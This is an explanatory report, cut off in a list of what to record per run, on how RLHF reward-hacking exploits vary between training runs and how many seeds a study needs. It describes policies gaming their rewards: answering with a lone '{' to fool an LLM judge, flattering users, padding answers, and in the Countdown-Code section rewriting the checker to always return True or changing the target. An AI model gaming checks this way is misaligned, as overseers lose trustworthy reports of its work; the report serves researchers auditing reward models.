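# How Much the Reward Model Exploits Found by RLHF Vary from Run to Run, and How Many Runs a Study Needs

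## Training against a fixed reward model, and what a single run can show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score every answer in a long training run, which would be very expensive to do with people. But it only approximates people's preferences, and a language model trained against it for long enough often produces answers that score highly but that people would reject.

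Researchers sometimes deliberately train a language model until it exploits the reward model, because the bad answers reveal the reward model's flaws. Each run depends partly on chance, through the order of the prompts and the words the language model samples. Two runs with the same settings can therefore expose different flaws, or the same flaw at different times. Anyone who audits a reward model this way needs to know how much of a finding is due to the reward model and how much to chance.

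### The training loop

The language model in training is the *policy*, and the checkpoint from which the reinforcement learning starts is the *initial policy*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the usual order of work. The initial policy, which has already learned from example answers, writes two answers to each prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. The reward model gives any answer y to a prompt x a number R(x, y), and it learns to fit the labels under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

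P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated policy then answers the next batch. The reward model is "frozen", meaning its weights do not change during the run. Most of this literature uses one of two update algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of answers that score better than expected, and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. Group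 relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and rates each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average.

Many set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. The objective is then R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π is the policy, π₀ is the initial policy and β is a small constant (Wolf and colleagues use 0.0001).

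The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as ordinary fine-tuning with a different loss, because the policy trains on samples from its own current distribution. Chance therefore affects what the policy learns, since a high-scoring answer that it happens to sample early becomes more likely in later batches. The policy can't be rewarded for an answer it never samples.

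In this report, RLHF means training against a reward model that learned from preferences. Much of the recent work uses other rewards. Commonly, a language model judges whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer and returns yes or no. Other studies run the policy's code against tests. This report labels results from LLM judges and code tests, because a preference model gives graded scores to open-ended answers, and the variation between runs measured with one kind of reward may not hold for another.

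### Two scores and a distance

To see a reward model fail, a researcher needs a separate measure of quality. Human judgements would work but are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy against a proxy alone and scored its answers with both models. The *gold score* is still a stand-in for true quality, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment does not measure how the gold model differs from what people really want.

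They plotted both scores against a measure of how far training had moved the policy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of the trained policy from the initial one:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers y that the trained policy samples

The KL between the trained and initial policies is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the policies are identical. At 10 nats, the answers the trained policy writes are typically e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under it as under the initial policy. Drawing 60,000 answers from the initial policy and keeping only the one the proxy scores highest also gives a KL of about 10 nats, without any training. Reinforcement learning often reaches hundreds of nats.

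KL is also an imperfect measure. Policy changes unrelated to the reward increase it, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods, though they found clean trends within a single method.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy scores zero on both the proxy and the gold standard. At small KL the two scores rise together, and the proxy is a fair guide to quality. The gold score then levels off, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps climbing, which is usually called overoptimisation. The KL at which the gold score peaks is the *peak-gold KL*. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave better gold scores, and a two-parameter formula in the square root of the KL fitted the gold curves well.

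The drop in gold score can be large. Wolf and colleagues trained a policy of about 410 million parameters against proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, with a gold reward model of 7 billion. In the first round of training, gold scores fell below zero once the KL passed roughly 200 nats.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of this decline to training, which moves the policy towards answers unlike the initial policy's answers that the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, for example, the proxy may give ever higher scores to ever longer answers, far past the length at which readers benefit. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Noise in the proxy cannot explain a fall like this. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent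 noise, both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then selects partly on noise, but the gold score never falls. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of any expected gain in the proxy is real.

Which answers a proxy misjudges matters more than how many it misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) computed the trade-off between KL and quality for several artificial patterns of error. With proxies that misjudge the best-scoring answers, quality was acceptable at small KL but collapsed as KL grew. A proxy that ranked the top tenth of answers correctly and the rest incorrectly came close to the best achievable curve at moderate KL. A test of accuracy on ordinary answers can miss the most harmful errors, because the initial policy seldom produces the answers on which they occur.

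Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that an overfitted model does badly on held-out examples of its training task, whereas an over-optimised policy gets better at scoring well with the reward model, even on new prompts. Those higher scores no longer reflect progress towards the intended goal.

The rise and fall is common but not universal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also reports it in direct policy optimisation, which has no separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every pair of answers correctly, so using it to choose the best of many answers does no systematic harm. If a run's gold score never falls, the proxy's errors may be in answers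 that optimisation does not reach, or the run may have stopped too soon.

### Running into the failure on purpose

A flaw does much less harm when a training run exposes it in a laboratory than when users expose it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the reward included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users, which overpowered the other rewards during training, and the offline benchmarks looked good throughout.

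Some groups therefore use reinforcement learning to search for exploits. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to produce unusual answers that the target reward model scores highly, then uses those answers to train a more robust reward model. The same kind of search in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) produced nonsense answers that all counted as successful attacks at the final evaluation and, on average, scored well above reference answers from GPT-5.

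An *exploit* is a kind of answer that the reward scores highly and the gold score does not. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a plain example in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and any answer it rejected went to a judge, a small language model they had fine-tuned for checking, which could still pass it. After about 450 training iterations the reward rose sharply. At each checkpoint the researchers also sampled 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers, and those grades fell steeply towards the end. The policy had largely stopped doing mathematics. Most of its exploits were either a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the rules rejected and the judge marked correct.

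On ordinary answers, this judge did better than the model it was fine-tuned from, with precision of 0.73 compared with 0.68 and recall of 0.62 compared with 0.49. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) later gave both judges a single "{" as the answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% of them, and the original model accepted it on 13%.

Weaknesses differ between rewards. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in a much larger LLM judge when a model trained against it collapsed into producing only openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:". Answers shrank to under 30 tokens while the KL surged. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a learned reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

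### One run is one draw

Suppose that a team trains one policy against its reward model, sees the gold score peak at 60 nats and finds that the policy now apologises in every answer. Each finding is one draw from the distribution of outcomes that the same *recipe* (the initial policy, reward, prompts, hyperparameters and anything else fixed on purpose) could have produced. From this run alone, the team can't conclude that apology is the reward model's exploit or that 60 nats is the safe limit, and it can't estimate how much either outcome varies from run to run.

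A run that shows no exploitation is no safer to interpret. Huang and colleagues also trained against the model from which they had fine-tuned their judge and saw no exploitation, although that model had failed many of their direct probes. They suspected that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller policy against the same model on hard problems, and exploitation appeared in one of three runs. One important difference is that they had planted exploits in the policy's fine-tuning data to make them more likely, in amounts that varied from run to run. Still, a researcher with only one of the other two runs would have reported that training against this judge does not lead to exploitation.

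The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds overoptimisation across training methods and model sizes and rejects the idea that it is an accident of particular runs. The details can still vary from run to run, and three of them need to be measured separately.

In one set of three runs by Lyu and colleagues against a single LLM judge, a different pattern took hold first in each run. This was partly by design, because the planted amounts changed along with the random seed. Which pattern came first depended on how often the policy produced each one and how often the judge accepted it. The dominant exploit can also change within a run. In one of the three, "{" later overtook the pattern that had come first, so a researcher who looked only at the final checkpoint would have named a different exploit from one who watched the onset.

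The *onset* of exploitation is the first training step at which it passes a stated threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) set the threshold at half of all sampled answers and trained coding policies with rewards from code tests that had known loopholes. Repeated runs of the same recipe reached the threshold at different steps, so the paper treats onset as a distribution to predict. A run that ends before onset is *censored*, and it shows only that any onset would have come after the last step.

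The point where the gold score peaks is measured as a KL distance in nats, while the onset of an exploit is measured in steps, and the two need not move together. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If two runs follow the same quadratic path and one peaks 10% later in steps, its KL at the peak would be about 21% higher. The peak also need not coincide with the onset of any one exploit, because the gold score averages over all answers and turns down only when the losses from exploits outweigh the gains elsewhere. Measurement noise adds further variation. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run, which gives about 20 points on each curve, and the highest of 20 noisy points can shift from one run to the next even if the underlying curves are the same.

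## Choosing which sources of randomness to vary

An RLHF study has several sources of randomness, some of which affect the study before the policy's first reinforcement learning step. Researchers who repeat runs must choose which sources to vary and which to hold fixed, and that choice determines what the spread between runs measures. The table lists the sources in the order they occur.

| Source | What changes from run to run | What a study learns by varying it |
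|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the initial policy | The starting weights, and with them the answers the policy already tends to write | Whether a finding depends on one particular starting checkpoint |
| Reward model training | The starting weights of the layer that outputs the score (the "head") and the order of the preference data | Whether other reward models trained on the same data share an exploit |
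| Prompt order | Which prompts the policy meets early and which late | Whether the policy finds the same exploits when the prompts come in a different order |
| Response sampling | Which answers the policy happens to write | How much a result depends on lucky draws |
| Minibatch order | The order in which the update algorithm works through the sampled answers | Whether the order of updates matters in itself |
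| Numerical nondeterminism | Rounding in the arithmetic, even when every seed is the same | How closely someone else could reproduce a run from its published seeds |

Retraining the reward model with a new seed produces a different reward model, which may have different exploits. Suppose an auditor retrains it before each of ten runs, and three of the policies learn to apologise in every answer. The auditor now knows something about reward models trained on this data, but not how often policies trained against the one they plan to use would learn to do this. To find the exploits in one particular reward model, the auditor should freeze it and vary the other sources of randomness.

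The seed of the initial policy matters because exploits often develop from answers that the policy already writes occasionally. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed in accuracy by up to 7.7 percentage points, a bigger effect than any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, so a seed can change one behaviour a lot and barely affect another.

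The remaining sources act while the policy trains. Prompt order is the easiest to control. Deng and colleagues count it as part of the recipe, and they ran ten seeds for each of eight recipes. PPO usually splits each batch of sampled answers into minibatches and goes through them several times in shuffled order. Minibatch order is harder to isolate because common training software uses the same seed for this shuffling and for sampling the answers.

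### What "three seeds" can mean

A paper that reports "three seeds" may have varied almost any of the sources of randomness in the table, or none of them. Three papers from 2026 illustrate the range.

*dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports results across three evaluation seeds, but each model was trained only once because of the cost. The scores agree closely (0.928, 0.925 and 0.929 on one benchmark), which shows that the evaluation is stable but not what a second training run would have produced.

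*WinDOM* (2026) repeated the training three times, starting each GRPO run from a byte-identical copy of one checkpoint. The 2-billion-parameter model was trained to click the right element in a screenshot, with a reward from a program that checks where the click lands. The seed changed which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order and the sampling of answers. Accuracy varied by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of three test sets. Re-evaluating one checkpoint three times on different GPUs gave exactly the same counts, so all of the variation came from training.

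*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran every stage of training with each of three seeds, starting each later stage from the checkpoint with the same seed. The spread across seeds therefore includes differences between initial policies, which the *WinDOM* design excludes. Direct preference optimisation generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on the following GRPO stage depended on the model and the metric.

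A study of exploits should state what each seed controlled. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) words this well, although each configuration was run only once. It states that one seed set both the prompt shuffling and the answer sampling in the GRPO stage, and that the GPU routines were not forced to be deterministic, so a new run might not give identical weights.

Evaluation also adds noise, which can be mistaken for variation between runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measures this noise for labels that sort training problems by difficulty. It compares sets of problems by Jaccard similarity, the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. With 32 samples, independently trained models had a similarity of 0.751. Two evaluations of a single checkpoint had a similarity of only 0.798, so resampling alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between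 training seeds. With 128 samples the share was still about 74%, though that figure comes from one pair of runs. Researchers who compare exploits across runs can make the same check by evaluating one checkpoint twice.

### Varying everything at once, or crossing two sources

The simplest design changes the prompt order, sampling and minibatch order in every run. The standard deviation across runs then estimates the total spread that someone repeating the recipe should expect. This design suits a search for exploits because all three sources of randomness vary in each run, but it can't show how much of the spread comes from each source.

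In a crossed design, the researcher picks a few prompt orders and trains with several sampling seeds under each one. The invented example below has 16 runs against one frozen reward model, and each entry is a run's peak-gold KL in nats.

| Prompt order | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 60 | 54 | 61 | 56 | 31.3 |
| B | 69 | 58 | 73 | 64 | 66 | 42.0 |
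| C | 45 | 54 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 14.0 |
| D | 64 | 77 | 68 | 63 | 68 | 40.7 |

Runs in the same row share a prompt order, so the variance within a row comes from sampling. The average of the four row variances is 32, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.7 nats.

The row means also differ, with a variance of 72. Part of that comes from sampling, because each mean averages only four runs. Sampling alone would give the means a variance of 32 / 4 = 8, which leaves 64 for prompt order, or a standard deviation of 8 nats.

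A run with a new prompt order and sampling seed would therefore have a variance of 64 + 32 = 96 and a standard deviation of about 9.8 nats. Two thirds of the variance comes from prompt order. A team that kept one prompt order and changed only the sampling seed would have reported a standard deviation of 5.7 nats, however many runs it did. Treating the 16 runs as independent also gives a standard deviation that is too low, 9.1 nats, because they share only four prompt orders.

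Seed 1 gives the same stream of random numbers under orders A and B, but those numbers apply to different prompts, so there's no reason to expect the two runs to be more alike than runs with different seeds. In this example, the seed means (the columns) vary about as much as chance would predict, so the calculation treats the four seeds as repeats within each order. The "sampling" variance also includes variation from minibatch order and numerical noise, unless the study controls them separately.

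Four prompt orders also give an imprecise variance estimate. If the effects are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the prompt-order standard deviation runs from about 4 to 32 nats, while the interval for the sampling standard deviation runs from about 4 to 9. If the true effect is smaller, the subtraction can give a negative number, which means the study could not detect an effect of prompt order. The calculation needs a numerical outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an exploit appeared, the counts in each row give a first impression. For example, an exploit that appears in all four runs under order B and in no other runs probably depends on the order.

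### What changes when the reward model's seed changes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the randomness in a reward model's pretraining from the randomness in its fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, differing only in the seed that set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

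On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 reward models performed almost identically. For the 770-million-parameter models on a dialogue dataset, accuracy averaged 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The models disagreed much more about answers that optimisation had selected. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers to a prompt, they chose different answers more than half the time. During RLHF on a summarisation task, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers also diverged, most when the KL penalty was weak. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed substantially less than models that shared one. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how different two reward models can be.

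Only some exploits depended on the seed. After RLHF on the dialogue task, about half of the policy's answers were lists when it trained against three of the five reward models, compared with roughly 8% of answers in the preference data. The share was lower with the other two reward models. On summarisation, policies wrote much longer summaries whichever reward model they trained against. When the reward was factual consistency, all of them wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The researchers suggest that reward models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes far from that data. An exploit that appears across seeds is therefore likely to come from the data or the method, and retraining with another seed is unlikely to remove it. The list result is less certain because the comparison shows one curve for each reward model, so chance in the policy's training could account for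 some of the difference.

Later studies have mostly varied fewer sources of randomness. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) compares what it describes as ten identically trained reward models, which are ten linear heads on one shared, frozen language model, trained together with a single summed loss. The median variance of their scores for the same answer was above 3 on each of four benchmark datasets, a standard deviation of more than 1.7 points. Score differences between preferred and rejected answers also varied, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset. The heads probably differ mainly in their initial weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about how two fully retrained reward models would differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the same ten-head design.

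Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue snippets of film reviews in at most ten tokens, with four runs for each reward head. This is the same layout as the example above, with reward heads in place of prompt orders, so the experiment could have separated the reward model's contribution to the variation from the policy's. However, they pooled the scores of all the policies into one distribution. A larger reward model scored the policies, which under ordinary PPO averaged 0.34 with a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.19 for GPT-2 before training. The standard deviation of 0.24 is larger than the average gain of 0.15, but we can't tell from the pooled figures how much of the variation came from the reward heads.

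### Variation that remains under a fixed seed

Two runs with identical seeds can still diverge. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of the variation in language model outputs to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. That number depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions.

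Researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter model set to always pick the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With GPU routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), moving from two GPUs to four generally increased the variation, while 32-bit arithmetic largely removed it.

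Frozen reward models have the same problem. A user of RewardBench, a tool for testing reward models, scored one dataset with one model at batch sizes 1, 2 and 3. The model agreed with the preference labels on 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% of pairs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that the tool's maintainers traced much of the gap to ordinary mistakes, including the wrong formatting of the conversation. With the right format, agreement stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% at four batch sizes from 1 to 20, and the maintainers concluded that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable on most results.

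They also found a more serious fault in a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model. Five copies of the same text in one batch received scores from −1.98 to −2.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted 68% chance that people would prefer the highest-scoring copy to the lowest-scoring one, though the two are identical. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer would depend on its position in the batch. Scoring the same answers at different batch sizes and in different positions would catch such a fault before a study starts.

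Small numerical differences can grow quickly during reinforcement learning, because one changed token can alter an update and therefore every later batch. They can also bias the result, because the software that samples answers and the software that trains the policy often compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment on mathematics problems with checkable answers, the reward collapsed partway through a run with no correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for it or removed it, but they did only one run of each kind.

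Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical runs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small reinforcement learning study outside language models, reproduces part of a study of MONA, a training method that discourages multi-step exploits by limiting how far ahead an agent plans. The agent moves boxes on a 4-by-4 grid and can block a camera to collect its reward twice. Heath fixed the seeds and published the configurations, but warns that the training software can still make runs differ. The study doesn't measure how much they differ, since most settings had a single run.

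The other results in Heath's paper need similar care. Its headline comparison is between 91.5% reward hacking under ordinary training and none under MONA with ideal supervision. Both figures come from data that the original researchers released, not from new runs. Heath's own runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The best run with a learned supervisor showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time and may have learned too little to hack.

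Repeating a run exactly is possible, but it takes more than fixing the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeds control the sampling, while deterministic GPU routines and batch-invariant serving control the arithmetic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a collaboration with the slime project has extended this approach to whole reinforcement learning runs. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, matching the sampler and the trainer bit for bit made a run 2.4 times slower. That slowdown is worthwhile for someone who needs to replay a run to see how an exploit began, but an auditor looking for more exploits would do better to use the same compute for two ordinary runs with different seeds.

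## Deciding when two runs have found the same exploit

Two runs rarely produce the same answers word for word. To say that they found the same exploit, a researcher has to put their answers into one *exploit class*, a group of outputs that counts as a single exploit under a stated rule. A broader rule makes the runs look more similar.

Suppose a team trains ten policies against one frozen preference reward model and notes the main exploit at the end of each run.

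| Broad class | Narrow class | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Restates the question before answering | 1, 3, 7 |
| Padding | Repeats the answer in a closing summary | 2, 6 |
| Padding | Adds background that nobody asked for | 5, 9 |
| Flattery | Praises the question | 4 |
| Flattery | Agrees with a mistaken claim by the user | 8 |
| Flattery | Compliments the user's writing | 10 |

Under the broad rule, the ten runs found two exploits, and 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs match (53%). Under the narrow rule, they found six, and only 5 pairs match (11%). Depending on the rule, the team could report that the exploits are fairly consistent or that most runs disagree. Three of the six exploits under the narrow rule appear in only one run each, which suggests that more runs would find more exploits, and a later section uses this to make an estimate. The broad rule gives no sign of this because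 both of its exploits appear in more than one run.

The team therefore needs to choose the rule before comparing the runs, because anyone who has seen the ten results can pick the rule that gives the answer they hoped for. Ideally, the team would choose it using pilot runs that are left out of the comparison.

Neither level is right in itself, but one useful test is whether the same repair would remove both exploits. A penalty on length might deal with all three kinds of padding, but it would do little about a policy that agrees with mistaken claims. Broad classes can also combine opposite behaviours. *HARVE* (2026), a method for editing reward models to make them more robust, uses a taxonomy of 13 types in five categories. Its "sycophantic hacking" category includes both replacing an answer with legal disclaimers and dropping legal caveats that the answer needs. A penalty on disclaimers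 would correct the first and could make the second worse. A study that labels exploits at the narrow level and groups them afterwards can report both levels, while one that recorded only broad labels would have to go back to the outputs to report the narrow level.

### Countdown-Code: one kind of cheating or two?

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which true quality is easy to check. The reward comes from a code test, not from a preference model. The policy must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One file holds the problem and a space for the answer, and a second file holds the function that checks the answer. The policy returns both files, so it can solve the problem, or it can rewrite the problem or the checker. A separate check, which does not affect the reward, compares the answer with the original problem. Any answer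 that passes the test and fails this check is a hack.

The researchers examined two policies. The 3-billion-parameter policy learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The 7-billion-parameter policy learned to do so only after fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. When the task was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, the larger policy replaced the checker with a function that always returns True and left the answer empty. The smaller policy changed the target to 175, which equals 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

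| Policy | Sampling temperature | Answers that hack | Hacks that edit the test file | Hacks that remove the check | Hacks that change the target | Hacks that change the input numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuning then RL | 0 | 96.3% | 100% | 99.97% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, fine-tuning then RL | 1 | 85.0% | 99.96% | 99.96% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 3B, RL only | 0 | 60.7% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.80% |
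| 3B, RL only | 1 | 60.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.54% |

The last four columns are shares of the hacks, not of all answers, and one hack can appear in several columns.

Whether the two policies found the same exploit depends on the rule used to compare them. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that merges labels from eleven datasets into six broad categories, classifies overwriting a Countdown checker as "reward tampering", which it defines as directly modifying the mechanism that computes the reward. Changing the target does not modify that mechanism, so on a literal reading it belongs in another category. Khalifa and colleagues point out that both hacks require editing the files, and that comparing the files before and after would catch either one. A rule based on that comparison would count the two as the same exploit.

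The table also shows that a detector can completely miss an exploit its author did not expect. A team that had studied only the 7B policy might reasonably have written a detector for edits to the test file. That detector would have flagged none of the 3B policy's cheating, which occurred on 60% of problems.

The sampling temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, also changes the measured rate. The 7B policy hacked 96.3% of the time at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, and the same policy hacked 85.0% of the time at temperature 1. The 3B policy's rate barely changed. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning concentrates the policy on one stereotyped response. Sampling at temperature 0 shows only one answer per prompt, so it can exaggerate a common exploit and hide a rare one. For example, the 7B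 policy's few target changes appeared only at temperature 1. Rates from different runs are comparable only at the same temperature, and the temperature used in training is the natural choice.

None of this measures variation between seeds, because the two policies differ in size, training route, and how much of the model the training updated. Khalifa and colleagues argue that the cheating demonstrations taught the larger policy a specific way to cheat. There is some support for this, since o4-mini's own cheating included rewriting the checking logic. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, the same 7B model hardly hacked during reinforcement learning, which shows that the demonstrations led to the hacking. Showing that they also determined its form would require fine-tuning the same model on solutions that change the target instead.

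### Ways to label the outputs

Written rules are the most repeatable method. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models as agents on tasks with available shortcuts, without training them on those tasks. It applied rules to each agent's log of commands and file edits to sort the exploits into six categories. One attempt at a task can fall into several categories, so the study recorded all of them and chose a primary one by a fixed order of priority, with tampering first. The fixed order makes the primary label reproducible, but the label may not describe the exploit the agent used most. For example, if an agent takes nearly all its answers from leaked metadata and edits one protected file, its primary category is tampering.

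Thaman checked the rules by hand on 50 flagged and 50 unflagged attempts. The check confirmed 47 of the flagged attempts and found no exploits among the unflagged ones. However, finding none in 50 is still compatible with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged attempts. The rules flagged only 6.5% of attempts in the standard environment, so they could be missing nearly as many exploits as they catch. Thaman warns that new kinds of exploit may escape the rules and treats the reported rates as lower bounds. The same limit applies to the detectors that Lyu and colleagues wrote for 14 families of fake answers, even though those detectors agreed with blind human labels on all 150 responses in a check.

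People can recognise an exploit that nobody has described before, but they are slow and do not always agree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most outputs have the same label. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to flag policies that tailored their code to the visible tests in coding benchmarks, and compared its labels with people's. For the 7B model before fine-tuning, the labels matched 96% of the time on LeetCode problems, but kappa was 0.60. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. Across all the models and both benchmarks, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

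The hard cases there were ordinary bugs. One solution passed the visible tests despite mishandling overlapping intervals, and the researchers did not count it as a hack because the code made a real attempt at the problem. Another was hard-coded to return 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], which were exactly the visible tests. Answers with high proxy scores and low gold scores also include both exploits and ordinary mistakes.

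Language models can label far more outputs than people can, but two of them may agree and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, used two LLM judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs (κ = 0.872). On tasks where the data contained no signal to learn, κ fell to 0.52 because the judges differed on what counted as noise and what counted as cheating. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, most of them difficult, and when the two judges agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23. In the agent tasks of *Incident-Arena* (2026), judges agreed more on how to rank runs by suspiciousness than on how to categorize them. An LLM may therefore be more useful for choosing which outputs people should read than for assigning the final class.

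LLMs can also propose the classes, but their proposals then need grouping. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by one preference reward model, then filtered and combined them into six candidate exploits. Combining the explanations differently could have produced four or ten.

A larger example comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained policies against two preference reward models, one for counselling replies and one for short stories. Every five steps, an LLM read 32 recent answers and proposed penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. A second check, instructed to reject when in doubt, rejected any proposal that overlapped with an active penalty. Even so, about five of the 20 counselling penalties describe much the same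 habit, giving an explanation the patient did not ask for. They include "Unwarranted psychoeducation inflation", "Unprompted psychoeducation mini-lecture" and "Over-narrated psychoeducation before proposal". The check covered only active penalties, so a habit whose penalty had lapsed could return under another name.

Such overlap inflates any count of exploits. Without the penalties, replies at the end of training showed more than four of the 20 habits on average, but a single long lecture could account for several of them. Overlap does not affect the share of replies with at least one habit, which was over 90%. It does complicate comparisons between runs. Baldo and colleagues retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs chosen to correct the habits they had found, and report that the next run produced mostly different penalties. Some of the new penalties may describe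 old habits under new names, since an LLM wrote the second list from scratch.

Some exploits can't be detected from a single answer. When Baldo and colleagues trained without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither is a fault in a single reply or story, so a study has to compare how often words and formats occur in the outputs of the trained policy and the initial policy.

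Clustering needs no list of exploits in advance. A researcher collects the answers with high proxy and low gold scores, groups similar ones automatically, and reads a sample from each group. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses a similar method to separate hacks from honest answers. It computes a "fingerprint" for each answer from the model's gradients and splits the fingerprints into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. An expert who does not know the loopholes then decides which group contains the hacks. The paper reports that the procedure is robust to the clustering seed. But the researcher still has to choose between broad and narrow classes when setting the number of groups. The groups may also follow the topic of the prompts, and a rare exploit can be hidden in a large group. A study should pool the outputs of all its runs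 before clustering, because groups made separately for each run have no common labels.

Whichever method a study uses, it should report how many of the answers that score high on the proxy reward model and low on the gold model fit no class, as a share of all such answers. If that share is large in some run, someone needs to read a sample of the unclassified answers, define the missing class and relabel every run. The study can do this only if it saved its outputs. This check still misses any exploit that the gold model also overrates.

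### What to record for each run

A study that compares exploits across runs needs the following from each one:

- The first exploit, meaning the class whose share of sampled answers passes the threshold earliest, and the step at which it does so (the onset).
- The final exploit, meaning the class with the largest share at the end. An average over the last few evaluations is steadier than the last checkpoint alone.
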